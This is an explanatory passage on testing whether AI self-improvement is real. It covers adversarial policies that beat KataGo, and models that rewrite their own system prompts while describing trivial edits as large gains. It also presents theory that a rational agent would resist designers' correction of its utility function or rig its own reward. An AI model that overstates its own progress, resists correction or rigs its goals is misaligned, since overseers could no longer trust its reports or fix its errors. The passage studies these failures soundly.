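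DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, AlphaStar, trained in a league that contained earlier versions of its players and "exploiters", opponents trained to expose weaknesses in the others. The league began with agents trained by supervised learning (DeepMind, 2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster level in online games and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Those players were outside the league, so the ranking is an external measure of AlphaStar's skill. But it doesn't show how much the league contributed, because AlphaStar also learned from human games.

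An exploiter, a program trained to beat particular opponents, can be a poor player. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that when beating those opponents is the only requirement, training may find a weak strategy that happens to do it. A program's ranking against ordinary players gives little idea of how it would do against an opponent built to beat it.

### Superhuman programs that a weak player can beat

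In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play and is far stronger than any human. The adversary trained in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Once KataGo had a hard-coded rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

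So the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

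KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions taken from the attack. The original adversary soon stopped working, but training it further produced variants that won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type that language models use. The table gives the win rate of an adversary trained for each opponent and the opponent's steps of lookahead per move.

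| Opponent | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before defensive training | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same network | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped, but searching ten million steps takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Defensive training generally made new attacks harder to find and less reliable. Still, in these 2024 tests, every defence failed against a newly trained adversary. Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, and a human player can easily learn to defend against them.

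The nine rounds are the closest test here of learning from an archive. The final defender beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds, yet it lost 42% of its games against the ninth. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Beating every past opponent was therefore poor evidence that the defender could handle the next one.

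They suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. Both sides have the same blind spot, so neither is likely to set up the position that would expose it. The rules would score such a game correctly, but they can't reveal the weakness if the game is never played.

Wang and colleagues point out that these results conflict with the spinning-top model, which predicts fewer cycles among the strongest players. One possible explanation is that KataGo is further from perfect play than its record against people suggests. The spinning-top study also sampled mostly ordinary search programs, so it would probably have missed an opponent trained to beat one particular player.

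### Programs that fight their ancestors

Language models can also write the players. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs, called warriors, for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Each warrior starts at a random place in a shared memory of 8,000 cells, and a simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. The aim is to be the last one running. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code with an instruction that makes the opponent crash.

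In a battle between N warriors over T time steps, the survivors at each step share N/T points equally:

fitness of warrior i = sum over time steps of (N/T) × alive(i) / (number of warriors alive)

Here alive(i) is 1 while the warrior is running and 0 afterwards. If one of two warriors crashes the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating its opponents early.

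Each run starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t, the system searches for the warrior with the highest expected fitness against its predecessors, w₀ to w_(t−1), and adds the winner to the history. Older warriors never change.

Within a round, the search sorts candidates into a grid by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. GPT-4.1 mini then modifies a randomly chosen candidate, and the new version replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. When the researchers put all candidates in a single cell, the search did worse, especially in later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly gained from branching off versions that weren't the best.

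The model only proposes code, and the simulator decides which code survives. Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of the search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Collectively, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of these opponents, but the average evolved warrior did so against only 27.9%. The search had found real solutions for almost every target, though most of them worked poorly against other opponents.

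The full experiment used 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. To test generality, the researchers had the evolved warriors fight 317 human-written ones and measured the share that each beat or tied with. Apart from its starting warrior, a run trains only against its own creations, so this shows how well its warriors perform outside their own lineage. Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the strongest warriors, which the researchers selected as an example, beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4.4%.

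Increasing the number of previous champions that each new warrior had to face from one to ten reduced three-way cycles by 77%. This supports the argument for a long history. But warriors became more general at every history length, even when they faced only the latest champion, so a long history can't be the whole reason they did. Later rounds also started from all the earlier champions, so their warriors built on more total search than the single-round warriors did. This may explain part of their advantage.

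Warriors from different runs became more alike in how they performed against human-written ones, but not in their code. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a weak pull towards a general-purpose way of fighting. This is encouraging, because a run that adapted only to its own earlier warriors would have no obvious reason to end up performing like the others. But nobody trained an adversary against the final warriors, so they may have weaknesses like KataGo's that the 317 test opponents don't exploit.

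### What carries over to judged tasks

Cycles can arise whenever a system ranks versions by comparing them in pairs. If a judge prefers a detailed essay to a lively one, a lively one to a concise one, and a concise one to a detailed one, each new version can beat the last without improving even by the judge's own standard. Comparing each new version with many older ones would reveal the cycle. Tests that score each version separately, like those used to select coding agents, avoid cycles because a version that solves 30 tasks always ranks above one that solves 25 of the same set.

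Comparing a new version with a long history of earlier ones doesn't correct a stable bias in the judge. In the earlier example, the hypotheses' Elo ratings climb because each version adds a sentence the judge favors. The newest version would still tend to beat every other version in the archive, so the ranking would be consistent and have no cycles. The absence of cycles is therefore no evidence that the judge is right.

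Exploiters are also harder to interpret when a judge, rather than the rules of a game, decides who wins. If an adversary beats KataGo under the rules, KataGo must have made a losing mistake. But a model trained to beat an older version in essay comparisons may have found a weakness in either the older version's essays or the judge. Either finding is useful, but telling which it is requires an outside measure.

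Even Core War could become a judged task. Battles take a lot of computation to simulate, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether a simple statistical model could predict a warrior's generality from its code alone. The predictions correlated at about 0.68 with the simulated results. Under the normal model described earlier, choosing among similar warriors by these predictions would give roughly two-thirds of the gain from choosing by the simulated results. The researchers suggest that such predictors might one day replace full simulations during the search. A search that relied on one could drift towards code that only resembles a winner's, and the developer would have to run the battles to detect the drift.

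## Models that rewrite their own instructions and define "better" themselves

In Stroganov's experiments with system prompts, the model writes its own instructions, decides what would make them better and judges whether they have improved. There is no equivalent of the Core War simulator, which decides which program survives, so the model's current preferences have more influence here than in any other loop covered so far.

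### Fifty-four runs

Each run started with an empty prompt, and the model repeated these steps:

1. It reads its current prompt and drafts a new one.
2. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft, and writes the questions itself.
3. It writes an evaluation of the results.
4. It commits the draft as the next version, with a note to its successor, or rejects it and drafts again.
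5. If it thinks that no further change would help, it declares the run finished.

Stroganov ran this loop with six models in three modes. In freedom mode, the model had no goal and could stop immediately. In happiness mode, its task was to make itself happier. In improvement mode, its task was to make itself better, by whatever definition it chose. Each model did three runs in each mode, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Runs normally stopped after 20 versions, but one GPT-4o run continued to version 101.

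The models declared themselves finished in 15 of 18 freedom runs, nine of 18 happiness runs and seven of 18 improvement runs. The results varied more between models than between these three types of run.

| Model | Runs it declared finished, out of 9 | Average final version | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18.1% |
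| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o (long run counted as 20) | 1 | 18.0 | 3.6% |

The Claude models usually stopped because their tests had revealed no problems. But they had written the tests themselves, and weak tests can miss problems, so stopping early isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

The models that kept going often made tiny changes and described them as large ones. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to one line of its prompt and called the result "a genuine step forward". GPT-4o's version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". Models rarely compared versions directly. In 1,764 test conversations in improvement mode, Stroganov found only 25 questions that a model had put to two versions of its prompt, although the count excludes reworded questions.

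In one of its happiness runs, Gemini-3 Pro kept returning to personas it had already dropped. It called itself the Weaver, then became the Gardener because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. It later gave up the Gardener because managing a garden is a burden, and became the Resonator, which it then found heavy compared with the Prism. The Weaver appeared three times in the run and the Gardener four. This resembles the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, but Gemini was criticising descriptions of its predecessors, so the run doesn't show how the personas would have ranked on their answers.

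### The blind re-check

Stroganov then tested whether the models would still prefer their changes without being told which version was newer. For a sample of the changes committed in improvement mode, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the older prompt and once under the newer one. The same model, using the older prompt, then chose which answer was better. If its choice changed when the answers swapped places, Stroganov counted the pair as indistinguishable. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this check.

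| Model | Newer version better | Older version better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 18 | 16 | 42 |

The models had approved all of these changes, but when judging blind they chose the newer version only 18 times and the older one 16 times. Most of the changes made no difference that the models could reliably detect.

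The results for individual models are less certain. If the old and new prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about 7% of the time (a two-sided sign test), and one at least as uneven as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time. Both figures assume the comparisons are independent, but Claude Opus's ten comparisons come from only five changes.

The re-check's set-up may also have affected GPT-5.1's result. The model's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge tended to prefer the older prompt's shorter, more concrete answers. Stroganov limited answers to 800 tokens in the re-check, a tenth of the original limit, so some of the longer answers may have been cut off.

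GPT-4o reversed its choice in all 20 comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. A judge that guessed at random would pick the same answer in both orders about half the time, so GPT-4o must have been choosing mostly by position. This could happen if the edits changed nothing, but also if GPT-4o can't tell good answers from bad ones. Pairs with one obviously worse answer would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the re-check had none.

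Sixteen of the comparisons tested a model's first prompt against having no prompt. The first prompt won nine, lost five and made no reliable difference in two. An empty prompt is hard to beat because the model then behaves as its developer trained it to. Most of the Claude models' success comes from these comparisons. The Claude models made only three later changes in total. Of the six comparisons that tested those changes, two favored the newer version, two favored the older one and two found them indistinguishable.

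Like the models' own tests, the re-check used only one answer from each prompt, and a second attempt at the same question might have come out better or worse. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for this variation. Stroganov searched 631 rationales, evaluations and declarations from improvement mode and found none that treated the model's own test as noisy.

A larger sample would make these results more precise, but it still wouldn't show whether the newer prompts are better, because the judge is always the model that wrote them. Stroganov also used a second judge, the same model with no prompt, which agreed with the first on 51 of the 60 comparisons between two written prompts. But both judges have the same weights, so if Claude Opus overrates a certain tone, it could write that tone into its prompt, and both judges could then prefer the resulting answers.

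The re-check therefore measures self-consistency, so its negative results are more informative than its positive ones. If a model defines "better" itself and still doesn't prefer its new version, the change has failed by the experiment's only standard. A preference for the new version doesn't show whether people would agree. Claude also helped write the manuscript, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias.

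### Where the model's standard comes from

When the models were told to decide what "better" means, clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as a value in most runs for every model, usually from the first prompt onwards. The models did not invent new values, and none adopted deception or power-seeking as a goal.

Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values outside the loop, without any system prompt. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The margins were small, partly because the comparison used only 14 broad groups of keywords. Still, the models seem to have judged themselves mainly by standards they had already learned in training.

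These findings describe what the prompts contain, which can differ from how the models behave. The wording was not entirely stable either. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from a prompt that had included it.

### Utility functions that protect themselves

A system prompt can change what a model does without changing the standard it judges by. A more capable agent might be able to change that standard too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would choose to do so.

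In the model, a utility function u gives each possible history a value between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent maximises the expected sum of these values, discounted by a factor γ at each step. Each action affects the world and also sets the agent's next utility function or its next policy (the rule it uses to choose actions). Three kinds of agent evaluate this choice differently.

| Agent | Which utility function it applies to the future | Whose actions it expects in the future | Attitude to changing itself |
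|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Its current or future policy's (the result is the same) | Wants an easier standard |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current policy's | Indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current one | Its future policy's | Rejects changes that would make it act worse by its current standard |

Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that playing properly scores an average of 0.5 a step, for a total of 5, and that an agent that no longer cared about chess would score 0.1 a step by the original function, for a total of 1.

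The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 5 and makes the change, while the realistic agent compares 1 with 5 and refuses. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing as before, so it expects 5 either way and may make the change even though it expects no gain.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only turn into versions that also act optimally by its original utility function. If a possible successor would act badly after some observation, it has a lower expected value than one that always acts well, because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. An optimal agent therefore doesn't choose that successor, and the same argument applies when its successor chooses.

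The idea appears in earlier work. Hibbard proved a weaker version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its goal only after proving that the rewrite is useful under its current goal.

The loops in earlier sections don't plan as these agents do, but scoring with a judge that changes resembles the hedonistic agent's method, while scoring with a fixed judge resembles the realistic agent's. Stroganov's re-check is closer to the realistic agent's method because its judge uses the older prompt.

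The theorem implies that the agent will keep whatever standard it starts with, even a bad one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers intended the function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations, for instance by making the chess program report a win.

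It also requires perfect optimisation. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents whose choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss, up to a constant, is

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound starts at 0.01 and reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. It grows because the agent discounts the future, so a change that does great damage 60 steps later counts today as a loss small enough to fall within the agent's margin of error.

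An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does much better. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01, the corresponding bound is 0.2, and it doesn't grow with time. These bounds are worst cases for agents that can change anything about themselves and that nobody corrects. But current models are clearly not perfect optimisers. In the blind re-check, GPT-5.1 preferred the older version more than twice as often as the newer one it had approved, so we can't rely on a model to keep its standard just because it aims to.

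### When preferring current values is a mistake

A realistic agent rejects changes to its utility function, but it has no reason to reject new information. Suppose version four of a model prefers long answers because it believes readers understand them better, while version five prefers short ones. A test of readers' understanding could show that version four is wrong, and by its own standard it should then switch to short answers.

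If version four values thoroughness for its own sake, the same test doesn't refute it. Version five would rather have something else, and no fact about readers settles which of them is right. (Someone who believes in moral facts would say that even a basic value can be mistaken, but a test of readers wouldn't reveal those facts either.)

A value can also be an estimate of what someone else wants. If version four favors long answers on the assumption that its users prefer them, the users can correct it. An agent that treats its current values as an estimate should accept the correction, but one that treats them as final will resist it. The two could look identical to an outside observer until somebody tries to correct them.

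Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, precisely define the difference between discovering a standard and choosing one. They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the standard it learns depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't alter.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and then adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact. If the child knows the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", they can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this second process "riggable" because the agent can push the result in a direction it prefers.

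A process for setting an agent's goal can be safe from rigging on average and still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can switch its goal to having the other side win. The chance that its goal will be a win for white stays at 50%, so it hasn't pushed the goal in either direction. But it will now get its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

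A model that checks its answers against a stored key has a fixed standard, as long as it can't edit the key. In Stroganov's improvement mode, the model can instead pick its own definition of "better" and its own test questions. It may still learn something from the tests, but it can also choose a definition that its next draft will satisfy.

### Whether later judgment deserves more trust

If two versions of a model disagree about values, each will tend to favour its own. This would happen whether the newer version had become wiser or had merely drifted, so the preference alone gives no reason to trust either version.

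The case for the newer version is that it has had all the experience of the older one and more. Philosophers have a principle of this kind for beliefs, which van Fraassen called Reflection. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, summarises it as treating your future self as an expert. In symbols,

P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r

Here P is your present degree of belief and P_new is your future one. If you learned that tomorrow you will think rain 80% likely, you should think it 80% likely now. Van Fraassen argued that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who violates the principle by offering bets at different times that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss.

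According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers nevertheless find Reflection implausible. Maher gives one reason in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992). You might expect to be sure after ten drinks that you can drive safely, but that is no reason to be sure of it now. The same problem arises if you know that you will forget something or see misleading evidence.

These cases suggest a weaker principle, that you should defer to a future self who will have gained evidence, lost none and reasoned well. Later versions of a model don't reliably meet these conditions. Further training can teach a model more mathematics but also leave it unable to state facts it once knew, as Davidson and colleagues found. A newer checkpoint might therefore deserve trust about algebra but not about history.

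One useful test is to show the older version the evidence that the newer one has. If the older version then changes its judgment, the two probably disagreed about facts. If it doesn't, they may have different values, or the older version may be too weak to follow the argument.

Reflection is about beliefs, and it is less clear that people should defer to their future values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self should consider future selves' values, though it may give its own somewhat more weight. Past selves' values can sometimes count too.

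This avoids giving either the oldest or the newest version the final word, but it doesn't apply well to an archive of models. GPT-4o produced 101 versions in one run, most of them near-copies of their neighbours. If every version had an equal vote, a model could increase the weight of its current values just by committing more versions. A model's values also matter to its users, whom a vote among versions would leave out.

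### Drift under selected training data

A model's values can shift during training without any version of it having chosen the change. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its later training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The researchers could partly predict the changes during DPO from the training data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74, but in a post about the work, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, they call their prediction results "somewhat inconclusive".

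Models can also drift without a judge. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained eight open models for five generations on a shared pool of text that the models had written. All eight drifted towards using fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". When human text made up a quarter or half of the pool, they drifted in the same direction, but more slowly.

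A judge can shift a model's values much faster. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to prefer risky gambles or insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two answers it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured that preference for gambles or insecure code again on separate prompts.

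The judge and the source of the answers varied between runs. The judge was sometimes the base model, without the added value, so the experiment covers selection by a judge in general, not just by the model itself. For gambling, the outside measure was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. The measure for insecure code was weaker because it relied on the model's descriptions of its own coding habits, which its frozen base model scored.

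Two quantities predicted how far selection would move the value in a round:

expected shift = spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. If half the answers choose the gamble, the spread is 0.5. With an agreement of 0.4, the expected shift is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so about 70% of the kept answers would choose the gamble, and training would move the model towards that rate.

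This is the formula for real gain under the normal model described earlier, with a value in place of quality. It leaves out a multiplier that is close to one, since keeping the best two of six draws from a bell curve raises the average by 0.95 standard deviations. Even if the judge gives no weight to gambling itself, the model will learn to gamble if the judge scores confident answers higher and those answers recommend the gamble more often.

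Using only first-round measurements, the researcher predicted each run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.431, so the value usually changed a lot, mostly in the first few rounds. The researcher had installed these values by fine-tuning and used small models and short loops, so the results can't be used to estimate how fast a larger model would drift.

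One set of runs bears on whether later judgment deserves trust, because the runs differed only in their random seed, yet the value rose in some and fell in others. The predictions were wrong about this because the judge's agreement with the value depended on the answers it was judging, and those changed as the model trained. The later versions can't all have been right about the value, and none had evidence about the world that the others lacked, so their disagreement is a clear case of drift.

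In one run, the spread had fallen so low that the value stopped changing. The researcher added answers from the base model, and the value began to change again. An archive of older versions could supply such answers, but the judge would still determine whether the value rose or fell.

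## How to test whether an improvement is real

A test of whether a gain is real works better if researchers plan it before the search begins, because afterward it is easy to find some measure on which the chosen version looks good.

### The test, step by step

Each step in this procedure catches an error that the earlier steps can miss.

1. Fix the measure. Before the search starts, write down which tasks will count, how to score them and how large a gain would matter. This stops anyone, including the model, from choosing a standard that suits the result.
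2. Blind the judge. Remove version names, dates and any notes in which a version describes its own improvements. This catches verdicts that depend on a label, but the judge may still recognise a version's style.
3. Swap the order. Show each pair of answers both ways round, and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. This catches a preference for whichever answer comes first or last. If most verdicts flip, the judge is no use for this comparison.
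4. Repeat. Ask for several verdicts on each pair, and have each version answer each question more than once. Repeated verdicts average out the judge's noise, and repeated answers catch a version that happened to write one good answer.
5. Select on one set of tasks and score on another. This catches a version that won because the first set happened to suit it.
6. Confirm the gain with an outside measure. This catches stable bias.
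7. Compare the result with a random choice from the archive, and with best-of-N at equal compute. This catches real gains that didn't need the judge or the loop.

A candidate can pass the first five steps just because the judge has a consistent bias. The outside measure can reveal this, but a developer who tests ten candidates on it and reports the best one needs another fresh set of tasks.

Comparing the version the judge picks with one picked at random shows how much the judge's final choice contributed. Suppose the original version answers 660 of 1,000 new questions correctly, the judge's pick answers 700, and a version picked at random from the archive answers 695 on average. The loop has produced a real gain of 40 questions, but the judge's final choice accounts for only five of them. Its earlier choices may have mattered more if they decided which versions the loop built on. To measure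 that, the developer would have to rerun the whole loop with random selection.

In a best-of-N comparison, the original version uses the same amount of compute as the self-improvement loop to write extra answers, and a majority vote or the same judge chooses among them. The loop's total should include every proposal, judgment and training run, even those that failed. Because training happens once but extra answers are needed for every question, a fair N depends on how many questions the model will answer. If the loop used as much compute as writing a million answers and the final model will answer 100,000 questions, the original version should get ten extra answers per question.

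### Two versions and a human panel

Suppose an old and a new version of a model answer the same questions. Each version then judges every pair of answers, and so do human raters.

| Judge | Prefers the new answer | Prefers the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 68% | 32% |
| Old version | 56% | 44% |
| Humans | 60% | 40% |

If the human verdicts are right, the new version is better, with a lead of ten points over an even split. The new version's own verdicts would put that lead at 18 points, eight of which are bias in its own favour. The old version's verdicts put the lead four points too low.

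The old version's judgments are useful even without the human judgments. If it favoured its own text, it should have preferred its own answers, but it chose the new version's answers more often. Self-preference can't explain that, although a preference that both versions share could.

Averaging the two versions' verdicts gives 62%, which is closer to the human figure than the new version's verdict is. If both versions favour themselves equally, the average cancels self-preference exactly. Each would then favour itself by six points, and the two points by which the average still exceeds the human figure would be a shared lean towards the new answers. But the table fits equally well if there is no shared lean and the new version favours itself by eight points and the old one by four.

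The table also can't reveal a bias that the humans share. Suppose the new answers are longer but no better, and people choose them 60% of the time because of their length. The correct figure would then be 50%, so the new version's bias would be 18 points, and the old version would overrate its successor by six points instead of underrating it by four. None of the percentages in the table would change. To detect this bias, the developer would need a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, such as how well readers can answer questions about what they read.

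It's even possible to get this table from judges with no bias at all. Suppose the new answer really is better in 70% of pairs. A judge who gives the right verdict 95% of the time would choose the new answer in

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68%

of pairs. Humans who are right 75% of the time would choose it in 60%, and an old version that is right 65% of the time would choose it in 56%. On this reading, the new version is simply the best judge of the three, and the humans understate the progress because their mistakes pull the figure towards 50%.

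Pairs with known answers can separate these explanations. An unbiased judge makes mistakes in both directions at the same rate. If the new version picks its own wrong answer over the old version's right one 20% of the time, but makes the opposite mistake only 5% of the time, it is biased towards its own answers. (As earlier experiments found, part of that bias may come from believing the wrong answer, not from recognising its own text.)

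### Every version as judge and as candidate

A developer with a longer archive can have every version score every version's answers. A simple model of the resulting table, for judge j and candidate i, is

score(j, i) = quality(i) + severity(j) + own × [i = j] + age × |i − j| + error

The severity term is negative for a strict judge. The own-version term applies only when a version scores itself, because [i = j] is 1 then and 0 otherwise. The age-distance term grows in size with the number of versions between judge and candidate, and is negative if judges mark down answers from versions far from their own.

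Here is another made-up example, without random error.

| Judge | Version one's answers | Version two's answers | Version three's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Version two | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Version three | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Every version puts itself first. A developer who asked only version three would see steady progress, from 6.9 to 7.2 to 7.6.

To find the bias, take two versions, add the scores they give themselves, subtract the scores they give each other, and halve the result. Quality and severity cancel, because each version appears once as judge and once as candidate on both sides of the subtraction. For versions two and three this gives

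(7.3 + 7.6 − 6.9 − 7.2) / 2 = 0.4

Versions one and two also give 0.4, while versions one and three, which are two steps apart, give 0.5. The extra step lowers the mark by 0.1, so the age-distance term is −0.1 per version, and the remaining 0.3 of the 0.4 is the own-version term.

The estimate of quality is the average of the two judges' scores. Version two scores version three 0.4 lower than itself, and version three scores itself 0.4 higher than version two. The average difference is zero, so the judges' combined scores show no improvement from the last round of training.

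With only two versions, a developer can't separate the own-version term from the age-distance term, because the only version a judge can score besides itself is exactly one step away. Using a single judge is worse, because when the newest version scores the whole archive, the oldest candidates are always the most distant, and a dislike of distant versions looks just like progress. If five versions each score all five, they give 25 scores for 11 unknown quantities, which leaves 14 degrees of freedom for checking whether the statistical model fits.

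The quality term includes any bias that all the judges share, so the table needs at least one row of scores from a judge outside the archive. If human raters score version three 0.2 marks below version two, but the estimate from the models' scores is a tie, the models share a bias of 0.2 marks towards version three.

The same model works for win rates fairly close to 50%. A developer should convert lopsided win rates to a scale like Elo first, because adding a ten-point bias to a win rate of 95% would give more than 100%.

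### How many comparisons it takes

A test needs enough comparisons to detect the gain that the developer cares about. For a true preference p, the approximate number is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

This assumes a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, so comparing two equally good versions would give a false alarm one time in 20. It also assumes 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five.

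| True preference for the new version | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Halving a version's lead over a 50% win rate roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Many of the differences between successive versions in this field are probably closer to 52% than to 60%, and studies with 100 or 200 comparisons can't detect them.

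Bias takes more data to measure than progress does, because it is a difference between two uncertain figures. With 780 pairs per judge in the two-version example, the humans' 60% would have a margin of error of 3.4 points. The new version's bias would be eight points, give or take 4.7, and the old version's would be four points, give or take 4.9. The developer therefore couldn't be sure that the old version was biased, and would need about 2,400 comparisons from each judge to detect a four-point bias reliably. Having all the judges assess the same pairs usually reduces both the margins of error and the number of comparisons needed.

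The comparisons must also be independent. Suppose ten raters judge each of 100 pairs, and verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,000 verdicts then carry as much information about the overall preference as

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270

independent ones. Spreading the same verdicts over 1,000 different pairs would be a much better way to measure which version people prefer.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study in which researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated thousands of ways to divide a rating budget, using data on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. About 1,000 ratings were often enough if divided well. Using many examples with a few raters each worked best for measuring agreement with the majority verdict. Capturing the range of opinion generally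 required more than ten raters per example, while the usual practice is three to five. A developer should therefore decide before collecting ratings whether "better" means that most people prefer an answer or that few people strongly object to it.

Testing more versions makes a false alarm more likely. Five equally good versions make ten pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Requiring a stricter significance level of 0.5% for each pair fixes this, but raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% preference from about 780 to about 1,330.

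One method is to have a model judge thousands of pairs and use human verdicts on a random few hundred to correct the model's average. This works, but it reduces human effort only modestly. If the new version in the example agreed with humans on 80% of pairs, the method would reduce the number of human verdicts needed by at most a fifth.

### Tasks without known answers

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can still plant errors in material and count how many a model finds. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust tested 15 language models on medical papers with planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The papers came from a 2008 study in which 607 human reviewers had found 27% of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half. In tests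 on 58 clinical trials published in 2026, detection reached 99%, so familiarity with the old papers probably doesn't explain the result.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Detection rates also don't measure false alarms, so a judge that objects to everything would get a perfect score. Half the papers in such a test should therefore be copies with no planted errors. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and a judge that finds them all might still be unable to rank two sound papers.

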